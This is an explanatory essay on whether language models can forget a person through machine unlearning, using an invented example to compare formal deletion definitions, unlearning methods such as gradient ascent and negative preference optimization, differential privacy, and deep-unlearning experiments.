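# Can a language model forget a person whom other people's data still describes?

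## How a language model comes to know about a person

A large language model is a program that predicts the next word of a text from the words before it. Developers train it on an enormous body of writing, much of it from the web, by adjusting billions of internal numbers (its parameters, or weights) until the predictions are good. A lot of that writing is about people, so a trained model can answer questions about many of them, although it has no separate entry for each person. Laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation let people ask a company to erase their personal data. If the data is in a database, the company can find the rows and delete them. What erasure means for a language model depends first on where its answers about a person come from.

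In an invented example, a woman named Ana, the target person, asks a developer to erase her from its language model. The training text includes her own records, which are posts on a running forum where she mentions her asthma. The rest is other people's data. Her brother Luka has written on his blog about his sister Ana's divorce, and her employer's website has a staff page with her name and her job, payroll clerk. Some of the text is relevant to her without mentioning her. A newspaper profile of Luka describes his childhood in a small mill town, and a local history records that the town had one secondary school.

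### Four routes to an answer

The model may reproduce what Ana wrote on the forum when asked about her health, and what Luka or her employer wrote when asked about her marriage or job. Staufer (2025), in *What Should LLMs Forget?*, tested whether 15 models gave true facts about 200 people a higher probability than plausible false ones. Memorization rose with a person's presence on the web and with the size of the model. Staufer and Morehouse (2026), in *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?*, report that GPT-4o and GPT-5 produced celebrities' dates of birth with a precision of at least 0.83, whereas a blind guess at the full date has less than one chance in 35,000 of being right. When ordinary EU residents tested GPT-4o on their own dates of birth, about 4% of the answers were right.

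A model can also learn about a person by deduction. No text gives Ana's home town, but Luka's blog identifies Ana as his sister and the newspaper places his childhood in the mill town, so a model that combines the two can probably name the place. A model can combine facts this way during training. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 (gave it further training on a small, chosen set of text) only on distances between known cities and places with labels like "City 50337". Every known city was at least 2,000 kilometres from the hidden one. Afterwards the model could identify City 50337 as Paris and answer questions about its country and food, although no single training document contained this information. The effect was unreliable, however, especially in smaller models, and it took about 5,000 examples for each hidden city, more than most private people leave about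 themselves.

A model can also combine facts when it answers, but how well it does this without writing out its steps varies. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), models failed to combine two newly taught, made-up facts this way, but could succeed when one of the two was a real-world fact. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), could not reliably beat guessing on a very simple two-step question about birth years, even with all the facts in the prompt. Larger commercial models do better. In Ryan Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of two-step questions and 34% of three-step ones, against 9.7% and 3.9% for the older GPT-4. His questions concerned Nobel laureates and chemical elements, which appear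 far more often in training data than Ana does. A model that writes out its steps avoids these limits because it needs to recall only one fact at a time, so what it can work out about Ana depends mainly on whether it holds the separate facts.

The remaining route, a statistical guess, needs no text about Ana or her family. Most people called Ana are women, so a model can guess that she is one. Staufer and Morehouse had 303 EU residents check what GPT-4o associated with their names. Its top answer was right for 94% of those who asked about sex or gender and 77% of those who asked about native language, but for only 7% of the 30 who asked about occupation. Guessing by name would produce roughly this pattern. Accuracy was also higher among people who thought their name gave away their background (50% against 28%). But guessing does not explain everything, because answers were right 61% of the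 time for facts that participants had seen or put online, and 32% for other facts. The tool also gave the model the first two characters of candidate answers, which probably makes the task easier.

Outsiders can't easily tell which route produced a given answer. Staufer and Morehouse suggest that policymakers separate direct data (from the person), indirect data (from other sources), inferred data and low-confidence guesses. These categories are close to the four routes but don't match them, because inferred data and low-confidence guesses are distinguished by how consistently the model repeats an answer. A guess based on Ana's name would count as inferred data if the model repeated it consistently.

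Suppose the developer removes Ana's forum posts and all their influence from the model. The model loses the fact that she has asthma, unless Luka has mentioned it too. It retains her divorce and her job, because other people wrote about them. It can also still deduce her home town, because none of the premises came from her posts. Its guess that she is a woman hardly changes, because that guess is based on thousands of other people named Ana.

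### Machine unlearning and the retraining standard

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that chosen data or knowledge no longer affects it, without training it again in full. The developer first divides the training data $D$ in two. The forget set $D_f$ holds the data whose influence has to go, and the retain set $D_r$ holds everything else. An unlearning algorithm $U$ then adjusts the weights. To judge the outcome, researchers compare it with the model that the training algorithm $A$ would have produced from the retain set alone. This is the retraining standard. Two training runs on the same data give slightly different weights, so the strict version, as Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, set it out, compares probability distributions over weights:

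$$U(A(D), D_f) \;\overset{d}{=}\; A(D_r)$$

The sign in the middle means "has the same distribution as". Agreement on a finite list of test questions does not establish it.

If the forget set holds only Ana's posts, a model that meets the standard perfectly will still report her divorce. To make the model forget more, the developer has to find the other text about her, including passages that call her only "my sister". Staufer points out that existing unlearning methods assume somebody has already found this text.

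Retraining the model without the forget set would meet the standard, but it takes too much computation to be a routine response. A developer that received a request every day could not retrain each time. *Who's Harry Potter?* (Eldan and Russinovich, 2023) reports that training the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, a small model by present standards, took more than 184,000 GPU-hours, or about 21 years on a single graphics processor. The faster method it proposes took about one GPU-hour.

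Xu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Unlearning*, describe an exact method called SISA that needs less computation. It splits the data into shards, trains a small model on each and combines their outputs. To remove a record, the developer retrains only the model for that shard, starting from the last checkpoint saved before the record was added. SISA requires extra storage and often produces a weaker model, since no part of the system learns from all the data. Developers also have to set it up before training, so it can't be used on a model that was already trained without it.

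### Approximate methods

Most work on language models therefore settles for an approximation. Write $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to text $y$ after prompt $x$. Ordinary training raises this probability for the training text. Gradient ascent does the reverse on the forget set, by minimizing

$$L_{\text{GA}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

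This logarithm has no lower bound, and the updates stay large even after the model has stopped producing the text. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, call the result catastrophic collapse: forgetting improves briefly, then the whole model degenerates and produces gibberish. Gradient ascent also penalizes the wrong words. In Eldan and Russinovich's example, Harry Potter introduces himself, and penalizing "Harry" after "My name is" mostly damages the model's ability to predict how people introduce themselves.

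Negative preference optimization, Zhang and colleagues' own method, puts a floor under the loss by comparing the current model with the original one, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$L_{\text{NPO}}(\theta) = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

Here $\beta$ is a positive constant that the developer chooses. The gradient is that of gradient ascent multiplied by a weight, $2\pi_\theta^\beta/(\pi_\theta^\beta + \pi_{\text{ref}}^\beta)$. The two models agree at the start, so the weight is 1. With $\beta = 1$, the weight falls to about 0.18 once the probability of a sentence about Ana has dropped to a tenth of its original value. It keeps shrinking as the probability falls, so the method nearly stops updating the model on sentences it no longer produces. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the method becomes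 gradient ascent again.

Neither loss protects anything outside the forget set, so developers usually add a penalty for damage elsewhere:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{forget}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{D_r}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

The second term is the ordinary training loss on the retain set, and $\lambda$ is its weight. Another version penalizes any drift from the original model's predictions on that set. Zhang and colleagues found that raising the penalty's weight from 0 to 2 improved both forgetting and general performance, perhaps because the model kept its sentence patterns and lost only the facts. Raising it further to 5 made forgetting worse.

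A different approach is to train the model on replacement answers. The simplest replacement is "I don't know", which suppresses information that the model may still hold or be able to infer. Eldan and Russinovich tried for something closer to real ignorance by estimating what a model that had never read the Harry Potter books would predict. They first trained a copy of the model further on the books and noted which words became more likely, since those are specific to Harry Potter. They also had GPT-4 list about 1,500 distinctive terms with bland substitutes ("Mystic Academy" for "Hogwarts") and recorded the original model's predictions for the altered text. They then trained the model to make these generic predictions after the original text. The probability of "magic" after "Harry Potter studies" fell from 0.22 to zero in 120 steps, with little loss on standard benchmarks. When asked who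 Harry Potter was, the model described a British actor, writer and director. An invented career is harmless for a fictional wizard, but a real person like Ana might not welcome one.

To test such methods on people, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024, *TOFU*) had GPT-4 invent 200 authors, fine-tuned models on 20 questions and answers about each, and then tried to remove 2, 10 or 20 of them. This is person-level unlearning, which targets everything a model can output about an individual. A method passes if a statistical test can't distinguish the unlearned model from one that never saw those authors. Gradient ascent and three other basic methods couldn't pass without making the model unusable. Later in 2024, Zhang and colleagues succeeded in removing 20 authors with negative preference optimization plus the retain penalty, and after tuning the penalty they could remove 90% of the authors. This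 is a real advance on an easy version of Ana's problem, because the benchmark supplies the complete forget set and the invented authors don't appear in other people's data, such as a brother's blog.

### Inference attacks and differential privacy

One way to check a developer's work from outside is membership inference, which tests whether particular data was used to train the model. Somebody with a copy of Ana's forum post could measure how confidently the model predicts its words; unusual confidence suggests that the post was in the training data. The test covers only that post, so the model might still be able to describe Ana even if the result is negative.

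Attribute inference means working out an unstated trait of a person, such as her home town or income, from other evidence. Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, compare an attacker who can use the model with one who cannot. The second attacker only imputes: given the known facts $v$ about a person, he picks the value $t$ of the unknown trait that is most common among people like her,

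$$\hat{t} = \arg\max_t \Pr[t \mid v]$$

Their experiments used classifiers trained on tables of personal records. Earlier attacks on these models did no better than imputation, but a new attack that inspected a model's internals did help an attacker who knew little about the population. When he had only 50 sample records, 50% of his 100 most confident guesses at who was Hispanic were correct, compared with 24% using imputation. Such attacks mostly gain knowledge of the population and work about as well on people whose records were never in the training data, so deleting Ana's data would not protect her from them.

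Differential privacy is a guarantee that a developer builds in during training. It holds for a training algorithm $A$ if, for any two data sets $D$ and $D'$ that differ only in one person's records, and any set $S$ of possible results,

$$\Pr[A(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D') \in S]$$

The smaller $\varepsilon$ is, the less one person's records can affect the result. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, they can raise the probability of any result by at most about 10.5%. Researchers have used the same kind of bound for approximate unlearning, to limit how far the unlearned model's distribution can be from the retrained model's. But Ana's guarantee covers only the records that count as hers, which don't include Luka's blog. Jayaraman and Evans found that differentially private training did not stop their attacks, because a pattern shared by thousands of people remains when any one person's records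 are removed.

### Three views of forgetting

The narrowest view is that forgetting Ana means removing her own records, so that what she supplied affects the model only through what others wrote in response. Computer scientists have turned this idea into formal definitions of deletion. A more demanding view is that the model has forgotten her only when nobody can recover the facts about her from it. This requires "deep unlearning", which also removes enough related facts to stop anyone from deducing the facts about her. Sceptics of both views reply that no useful model can fully forget a person, because the knowledge of families, towns and names that lets people deduce facts about Ana also makes the model worth using.

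## The view that forgetting means removing a person's own records

On the narrowest view of forgetting, a developer has done its duty to Ana once her forum posts no longer affect the model. It can leave Luka's blog and the staff page in the training data.

This view treats everyone alike. Ana may withdraw her posts because she wrote them, even if she was glad last year for strangers to read them. Luka wrote the blog, and his account of the divorce describes a year of his own life as well as hers. If Ana could have that account removed from the model, she could veto what her brother contributes to it, and he could presumably veto what she contributes. The view also gives the developer a task it can finish, though removing 212 posts and their influence may be hard. Making sure that nobody can learn anything about Ana may be an endless task, because the developer would have to work out what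 every other text in the training data implies about her.

Computer scientists have tried to define removal precisely. They assume the data holder is honest, because nobody can prove that a dishonest one has kept no secret copy. Even an honest holder needs a way to tell whether its deletion procedures work.

### Leaving no trace

Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan (2020), in *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten*, proposed the first general definition. It compares two worlds. In the real world, a person sends data to the holder and later asks it to delete everything she sent. In the ideal world, she never contacts the holder at all. Write $s$ for the holder's memory at the end and $v$ for everything that everyone else has seen. The holder complies if

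$$(s_{\text{real}}, v_{\text{real}}) \approx (s_{\text{ideal}}, v_{\text{ideal}})$$

where the sign means that no test can tell the two pairs apart with more than a negligible advantage. Garg and colleagues call this deletion-compliance. Later writers call it deletion-as-confidentiality, because the condition on $v$ amounts to keeping the data secret.

The condition on memory requires more than wiping a file. If a server stores files side by side, the gap left by a deleted file may reveal its size and owner, so the holder needs data structures whose layout doesn't depend on past operations. The holder also has to track where each person's data went, and check identities so that only the person who submitted something can have it deleted.

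The condition on $v$ is much harder to meet. If Alice posts a message on a public bulletin board and Bob reads it, he has seen something he would not have seen in a world without Alice, and deleting the message later can't change that. So a public bulletin board can't meet the definition, and neither can a public phone directory. Private cloud storage can, because only Alice sees her files. Garg and colleagues also give a weaker version for data holders that share data with companies able to delete it in turn, but it doesn't help when people have read the data.

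Godin and Lamontagne (2022), in *Deletion-Compliance in the Absence of Privacy*, argue that deletion and privacy are separate matters, and drop the demand for secrecy. Roughly, after deletion the holder may keep only information about Alice that other people have already seen. Cohen, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Control, Confidentiality, and the Right to be Forgotten*, object that this is too permissive, because a bulletin board that records who has read what could keep every post of Alice's that anyone had ever opened.

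### Deletion-as-control

Their own definition, deletion-as-control, puts no limit on how the data holder and other people use Alice's data before she asks for deletion. After the deletion, the holder's memory may depend on her data only through its effect on what other people sent in.

The real execution has three parties: the holder $C$, Alice, and an environment $E$ that stands for everybody else. They exchange messages freely until Alice asks for deletion and $C$ has processed the request. At that point $C$ has memory state $s$, and $q_E$ is the list of all messages $E$ sent to $C$. In the ideal execution Alice is absent. A dummy sends $C$ the messages in $q_E$, word for word and in the same order, no matter how $C$ answers. This leaves $C$ in a state $s'$.

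Ideally $s$ and $s'$ would simply be equal, but many holders, including developers who train models, make random choices. Write $R$ for the random choices that $C$ made in the real execution. A simulator, which knows $q_E$, $R$ and $s$, picks alternative choices $R'$ for the ideal one. The holder satisfies the definition if there is a simulator that achieves, for every possible Alice and every environment,

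$$R' \approx_{\varepsilon,\delta} R \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Pr[s' = s] \ge 1 - \delta$$

The condition on the left means that no event is more than $e^{\varepsilon}$ times as likely under one set of choices as under the other, apart from a small allowance $\delta$. In other words, the holder must be able to explain its exact state by what other people sent and ordinary randomness.

Cohen and colleagues give an example with strings of bits, but a dial with the digits 0 to 9 works the same way. The dial starts at a random digit and moves forward by whatever number anyone sends. If the dial starts at 4, Alice sends 3 and Bob sends 5, it ends at 2. Without Alice, it would also have ended at 2 if it had started at 7, which was exactly as likely as 4. Nobody can therefore distinguish the effect of her number from chance, so the dial satisfies deletion-as-control perfectly, with $\varepsilon =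 \delta = 0$, even though it does nothing when Alice asks for deletion.

Hiding a person's data without deleting it doesn't pass the test. If a website hides Alice's posts from readers but keeps them on its server, they are still in its memory $s$, and no message from anybody else would have put them there. Cohen and colleagues test the holder's memory as well as its later behaviour because a holder that has kept the data could publish it one day.

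### Why Bob's copy stays

The definition was designed for cases like the bulletin board. Suppose Alice posts that she is moving to Lisbon, and Bob copies her message into his own post. Alice then asks for deletion, and the board removes her post, leaving only Bob's in its memory. In the ideal execution, the dummy sends Bob's message again, even though Alice's post is not there to copy. The board stores the message and ends up in the same state as it did after the deletion, so it has complied.

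Cohen and colleagues let the copy stay because they want people to be free to use Alice's data until she withdraws it. Once Bob has read her post, it can affect what he writes in many ways. He might quote it, for example, or reply to it. Nobody can work out what he would have written if Alice had not been there, so the definition takes his messages as they are and tests only whether the holder has added anything of Alice's to them. As it stands, even a board that deletes Bob's copy at Alice's request fails the definition, because its memory would be empty, whereas replaying the messages would leave Bob's post there.

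The same is true of Luka's blog. Even if he mentioned Ana's asthma only because he had read about it on the running forum, the sentence is still his. Deletion-as-confidentiality wouldn't help her much here either. Luka knows about the divorce from being her brother, not from a developer, so he writes the same blog in the real world and in the ideal one. Both definitions use an imagined world in which Ana never dealt with the data holder but still has a brother, a job and an ex-husband.

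### Models that can ignore deletion requests

A developer can satisfy deletion-as-control without ever changing its model. It collects the data, trains once with differential privacy, deletes the data set and then ignores all deletion requests. Because of the differential privacy, a run without Ana's posts would have been almost as likely to produce the same model, which is the alternative explanation the definition requires. The $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ of the training carry over to the deletion guarantee.

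Cohen and colleagues disagree with Thudi and others, who reject any definition of unlearning that lets a developer do nothing and claim to have unlearned. For a single person, Cohen and colleagues seem right, because if Ana's posts made almost no difference to the model, there is almost nothing to remove. However, the developer has to decide before training to guarantee this small effect, and the guarantee doesn't cover facts about Ana that Luka holds.

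The differential privacy guarantee also weakens when many people leave, because the bound on $\varepsilon$ grows in proportion to the size of the group. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the records of 50 members of Ana's running club could together make a given model up to 148 times as likely. If everybody in the data set asked for deletion, the retraining standard would require a model no more useful than one trained on no data, whereas the differentially private model would work as well as before. Cohen and colleagues accept this for ordinary requests, but not in every case. If a company trained a model on data it had collected without proper consent, they think a regulator might reasonably make it give up the model, and that differential privacy should be no defence.

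### Finding the records

A developer that has not trained its model this way needs a forget set, so it has to find Ana's records. Under the formal definitions, taken literally, a person's data is whatever that person sent to the holder. Ana never sent the developer anything, so the definitions don't require the developer to look for her records. Its crawler collected her posts from the forum's server, and the dummy in the ideal execution would send them again. Ana has a claim only if the developer attributes each text to its author rather than to the website it came from.

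A developer often can't tell who wrote a record. If Ana posted as "trailmouse", the developer has no way to connect the account with her. Garg and colleagues excuse a holder in a similar case, where a user stores a scrambled version of her own name as a separate item and later asks the holder to delete only the name. The holder can't be expected to know that the two belong together. Ana can tell the developer that the account is hers, but that reveals something new about her.

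If she did post under her own name, other people probably share it. Staufer deals with namesakes in two ways when he probes what a model associates with a person. He puts up to four known facts about the person before the statement he is testing, so that the prompt identifies the person by more than a name. He also measures how much more probable the model rates "payroll clerk" after Ana's name than after a generic phrase such as "this person". He then subtracts a share of the same difference for people with similar names, so that what remains is more likely to be about this Ana.

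Staufer proposes to build forget sets from such probes, but they don't measure what the narrow view requires. A high score for "payroll clerk" shows that the model connects Ana with the job, but not whether it learned this from her posts or from her employer's website, and on this view only her posts have to go. *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026) has the same difficulty. Its method, which needs no access to the training data, prompts the model to write five to ten short statements about the target and then to describe how related people and things are connected to the target. It turns the answers into questions for unlearning. For Ana, the list might well include her divorce and her brother. That would suit somebody who wants everything about her removed from the model, but it goes far beyond her own records.

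The developer could search the training data for her posts instead, but it would also have to look for copies. Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, using 4,616 hit songs and 50 books. They found Rick Astley's "Never Gonna Give You Up" in at least 147 documents in a single training collection, and five-word matches covered 94% of the lyrics. Elsewhere on the web, they found the words in a Python file, a newspaper report on a flash mob and a review of a sandwich. Text can also be older than the work it appears in. A recent song by The Weeknd overlaps with training data from before its release because it quotes a poem from 1910.

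Jha and colleagues then tried to make six models stop reproducing 50 works while still reproducing others. They built forget sets with standard search tools and unlearned them with SimNPO, a relative of negative preference optimization. On average, this removed about 21% of the passages that the models could recite from the 50 works and 23% to 26% of those from works the models were supposed to keep. With the same kind of forget set, a different unlearning method removed 98% of the targeted passages in three of the models, but also 84% of the passages meant to be kept. Even when the researchers used the exact test passages as the forget set, SimNPO removed 86% of the passages meant to be kept along with 99% of the targeted ones. The researchers suspect that different works depend on overlapping text in the training data.

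Most of Ana's posts, unlike a pop song, probably exist in only one or two copies, so they are easier to collect in full. They may also share less text with anything else. But the experiment undermines the idea that the duty is definite, because a developer can compile a complete and correct list of what to remove and still damage what other people wrote.

Quotations and shared texts also make it unclear what belongs on the list. Suppose someone on the forum replies to Ana and quotes her post. If the reply contains the quoted words, the replay leaves them in place, as with Bob. If it only links to her post and the forum's software fills in the words, they disappear with the original. Or suppose Ana and Luka write a eulogy for their grandmother in a shared document. Replaying only Luka's edits would leave his sentences, possibly with gaps between them. If he pastes the finished eulogy into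 his blog, all of it counts as his. These are odd grounds for deciding whose words they are. A developer usually can't apply them anyway, because it has only the finished page and not the history of who typed what.

### Harm to people who did not ask for deletion

Even perfectly removing one person's data can harm someone else. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) shows this with the median, the middle value of a list. Suppose five people submit the numbers 2, 5, 7, 9 and 12, and the data holder publishes the median, 7. The person who submitted 12 then asks for deletion, which leaves two middle values, 5 and 7. If the holder publishes the lower one, it reveals the 5, which belongs to someone who didn't ask for anything. If it publishes their average, 6, anyone who remembers the 7 can work out the 5.

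The holder met the retraining standard because it computed exactly what it would have computed if the fifth person had never taken part. Deletion-as-control also permits this, because perfect retraining satisfies it.

Cohen, Kohen and colleagues also prove a stronger result, which answers the objection that an exact median was never private because the first one already revealed somebody's 7. There is a task that an algorithm can perform once, accurately and with strong differential privacy. But if the data holder performs it again after every deletion, an attacker who controls a few of the records can reconstruct almost all of the others by deleting his own. The number of records he needs grows with the size of the data set, but it can grow as slowly as one likes. No algorithm can prevent this if it keeps giving accurate answers for the remaining data.

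The proof uses a data set in which some records are blank markers. The number of markers determines which batch of questions the algorithm has to answer about the real records, such as how many have a certain property. The answers are approximate, and one batch reveals little. The attacker owns the markers, and each time he deletes some, the algorithm has to answer the next batch. By the end, he has enough answers to work out nearly every record.

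This task is artificial. The researchers also simulated an attack on k-means, a common method for sorting data into clusters, and deletions again sometimes exposed other people's data points exactly. They did not attack a language model. To do so, an attacker would need to compare many versions of the model, each retrained after deletions that the attacker had chosen. The attacker would have much less to compare if the developer handled deletion requests in large batches, and nothing to compare if the developer trained the model once with differential privacy and ignored the requests.

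The definition they propose protects the people who stay. Let $A(D)$ be what the holder first publishes from data set $D$, and $A(D, y_1, \dots, y_i)$ what it publishes after deleting the records $y_1$ to $y_i$. The holder is "undeleted-safe" for up to $k$ deletions if there is a simulator such that

$$\text{Sim}\big(A(D), y_1, \dots, y_k\big) \approx \big(A(D),\, A(D, y_1),\, \dots,\, A(D, y_1, \dots, y_k)\big)$$

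The simulator is given only the first publication and the deleted records. If it can produce all the later publications from these, those publications reveal nothing more about the people who stayed. Sums and bulletin boards pass this test. The five numbers add up to 35, so anyone who knows that 12 was deleted can work out the new total, 23. The median fails, because nobody can work out the new median, 5, from the old median, 7, and the deleted number, 12.

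The definition doesn't protect the person who leaves. An onlooker who sees the total fall from 35 to 23 learns that she had submitted 12. Similarly, somebody who compared a model before and after Ana's deletion might learn what she wanted to remove. Cohen, Kohen and colleagues accept this because they think she is entitled to take the risk if she understands it, whereas the people who stay never made that choice.

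### What remains of Ana

Suppose Ana asks to be forgotten, and the developer finds all of her posts, removes their influence completely and exposes nobody else. The model still has everything that other people's data reveals about her, and a stranger who asks about her may not notice any difference.

Defenders reply that Ana is asking for something other than deletion. Cohen, Smith and colleagues see the aim as autonomy rather than secrecy, meaning that Ana has a say in how her data is used, whatever other people know about her. They accept that some situations call for more protection, but suggest that the right to erasure may not be the best basis for it. If Luka reveals her illness, her complaint is about what Luka published, and she would have it even if she had never joined the forum.

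They also admit that their definition cannot express an existing compromise. When Google grants a request to be forgotten, it removes a page from the results for the person's name but not from other searches, so a determined searcher can still find a page that a casual one would miss. No formal definition of deletion yet accounts for how much effort a searcher makes. This matters for Ana because most people who ask a model about her will start with her name. It also weakens the argument about Luka's veto. If a developer stopped its model from repeating what he wrote about her, his blog would still be online for anyone who wanted his side of the story.

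## The view that forgetting means the person can no longer be recovered

Suppose a recruiter asks a language model about Ana and learns that she has asthma. If the recruiter rejects her because of it, it makes no difference to her whether the model learned it from her own forum post or from Luka's blog. People who hold the more demanding view of forgetting argue from harms like this that erasure exists to protect the person. On their view, a developer has forgotten Ana only when nobody can learn the facts about her from its model, regardless of who wrote them down.

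On the narrow view, Ana's protection depends on who wrote the records about her. *Privacy self-management and the issue of privacy externalities* argues that other people's behaviour can undermine a person's privacy however carefully she manages it herself. In *Your Data Is My Data*, Kamleitner and Mitchell point out that everyone holds personal information about others, whereas regulation concentrates on exchanges between two parties. A right that covers only a person's own records gives the most protection to people who have posted a lot about themselves and none to someone who has never posted.

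The harm can also come from a text that doesn't mention the person. In *Ragnhildur Guðmundsdóttir vs. The State of Iceland* (2003), a woman wanted to keep her late father's medical records out of a national health database. A district court had dismissed her case because it thought she had no standing. The Icelandic Supreme Court disagreed because her father's hereditary traits also revealed something about her, as Gertz explains in *An analysis of the Icelandic Supreme Court judgement on the Health Sector Database Act*. The newspaper profile of Luka similarly reveals Ana's home town.

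Carnegy Arbuthnott (2023) argues that people have reason to object when somebody digs outdated information about them out of an archive and publicizes it again, even if it is on the public record and they can't call it private. A model that answers questions about Ana on demand does something similar, so she may have reason to object even though, as defenders of the narrow view might answer, Luka's blog is public.

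*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Wei, Niu and colleagues, 2025) turns this view into a test. A model has forgotten a fact only if a strong adversary can't infer it by questioning the model about the fact or anything related to it. This is stricter than deletion-as-confidentiality, which leaves Luka's blog in place. Teaching the model to answer "I don't know" to direct questions about the fact isn't enough to pass the test either. *The Unlearning Mirage* (Shah, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that multi-step questions, or another name for the same person, can bring back facts that a model appeared to have lost.

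### Deep unlearning

The researchers who introduced deep unlearning in 2024 made this demand precise enough to compute. They write each fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Ana, brother, Luka). A rule produces a new triple from existing ones. Let $K$ be the facts a model holds and $R$ the set of rules. The deductive closure, $\Omega(K, R)$, contains $K$ and everything that follows from it when somebody applies the rules repeatedly until nothing new appears. Removing a set of facts $U$ deeply unlearns the target fact $k$ if

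$$k \notin \Omega(K \setminus U,\, R)$$

Superficial unlearning requires only removing $k$ itself. A deep unlearning set is minimal if putting back any one of its facts would make $k$ deducible again or restore it directly.

In the researchers' own example, the target fact is "Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross". The model also holds that Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross and that Camila's husband is Xavier Ross. The relevant rule is

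$$(A, \text{father}, B) \wedge (C, \text{husband}, B) \rightarrow (C, \text{child}, A)$$

With Wyatt as $A$, Xavier as $B$ and Camila as $C$, the rule restores the target as soon as the developer deletes it, so the developer also has to delete one of the two premises. One minimal set consists of the target and the fact about Wyatt's father, and the other consists of the target and the fact about Camila's husband. If Camila made the request, either choice also affects Xavier, because the model no longer connects him with his son in the first case or with his wife in the second. In both cases the model no longer connects Wyatt with his mother, and in the first it no longer connects him with his father either.

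The number of choices grows with the size of the family. Suppose the model also holds that Wyatt has a sister, Nora, and that Camila is Nora's mother. If the rules treat siblings as having the same mother, these two premises provide another route to the target. The developer now has to break both routes, and each has two premises, so there are four minimal sets.

The researchers find such sets in larger families by working backwards from the target. Their algorithm removes a premise from every rule that could produce the target, then repeats this for rules that could restore the removed premises. Finally, it puts back whatever it didn't need to remove. For more than half of the facts in their data, it found between 6 and 17 different minimal sets. Some facts required more than ten deletions.

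### The EDU-RELAT experiment

The data set, EDU-RELAT, describes 100 fictitious people. It contains 400 facts about family relationships, 300 biographical facts (a birth year, birthplace and job for each person) and 48 rules for deducing some family facts from others. The researchers made the families fairly realistic. For example, children were usually born in the same US state as a parent, and spouses had plausible age gaps.

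They fine-tuned four small, older models on these facts: GPT2-XL (1.5 billion parameters), Phi-1.5 (1.3 billion), and versions of Llama 2 (7 billion) and Llama 3 (8 billion). They then chose 55 family facts, five for each of 11 relationships, and tried to remove them one at a time.

The four methods were gradient ascent, negative preference optimization, a variant of Eldan and Russinovich's Harry Potter method, and task vectors. The task vectors method overtrains a copy of the model on the target fact, then moves the original model's weights in the opposite direction to the one the copy's weights moved.

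To measure success, write $U_A$ for the facts the model has lost after unlearning. Recall is the share of a minimal set that the method removed, using whichever minimal set $U^*$ gives the highest score:

$$\text{Recall} = \max_{U^*} \frac{|U_A \cap U^*|}{|U^*|}$$

Accuracy is the share of facts outside that set that the model still gets right. In the Flores example, a method that removes only the target has a recall of 0.5, because each of the two minimal sets contains two facts. If the method also removes the fact about Camila's husband and nothing else, recall and accuracy are both 1.

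On average over the 55 facts, no method reached 0.8 on both measures with any of the models. Gradient ascent on Llama 2 came closest, with an accuracy of 0.77 when recall was at least 0.8, and a recall of 0.75 when accuracy was at least 0.8. The Harry Potter method often couldn't reach a high recall however strongly the researchers applied it. Superficial unlearning was much easier, and gradient ascent could remove the target alone with little other damage.

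An accuracy of 0.77 means that the model lost about 160 of the 700 facts to forget one. Even then, the target might still be deducible. Blocking every deduction requires removing a complete minimal set, which would give a recall of 1. At any lower recall, the target still follows from the remaining facts. The researchers also adjusted the strength of each method separately for every fact, which a developer could do only if they already knew the minimal sets.

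The experiment also put the methods at a disadvantage, because they received only the target fact and could remove a premise only by accident. The results therefore show that these methods don't remove the right premises on their own, but a developer that knew which premises to remove might do better. Gradient ascent, negative preference optimization and task vectors generally did better on the two Llama models than on the smaller ones, and the researchers suspect that larger models better capture how facts are related. A later version of the work added real-world facts with one-step deductions, and the methods again either left the target deducible or removed too much other knowledge.

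### Clues weaker than rules

Strict rules work for an invented family, but in a real one Camila might be Wyatt's stepmother. Many real clues only make a fact likely. For example, someone who oversees a company's operations and signs its executive decisions is probably its chief executive.

Wei and colleagues therefore replaced the rules with a language model as judge. They took 200 facts for each of two models, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion, from a knowledge base built largely on Wikipedia. After unlearning, they tested each model on related facts in chains of up to three steps. They gave the facts it still affirmed to the judge, OpenAI's o4-mini, a stronger model, which rated from 0 to 5 how confidently the unlearned fact could be inferred from them. In one case, the unlearned model no longer affirmed with confidence that B+H Architects had created Brookfield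 Place in Toronto. But it still linked the firm to Brookfield Office Properties and identified that company as the building's owner, so the judge could infer that the firm had created the building.

In most settings, measured success fell by at least 20% when related facts were counted too, and in more than half it fell by over 30%. Some of these percentages mean little because the method had hardly removed anything. No method did well consistently. Negative preference optimization had one of the better results on Llama 3. On a scale where 1 is complete success, it scored 0.69 on the target facts alone and 0.585 with related facts included, while 94% of the model's answers about neighbouring facts stayed the same. With the same settings on Qwen, it scored 0.055 and 0.004.

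### Facts about two people

The main objection to this view is that acting on it damages true knowledge about relatives who didn't ask for anything to be forgotten. Xavier, for example, may be happy for people to know about his marriage. When gradient ascent reached a recall of 0.8 on the two Llama models, the models kept more than 80% of the biographical facts but only about 60% of the family facts, which were closer to the targets. Attempts to remove everything about a person have the same problem. In *Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models*, Han, Gutiérrez-Basulto and colleagues (2026) note that enlarging the forget set often harms what a model knows about closely related people.

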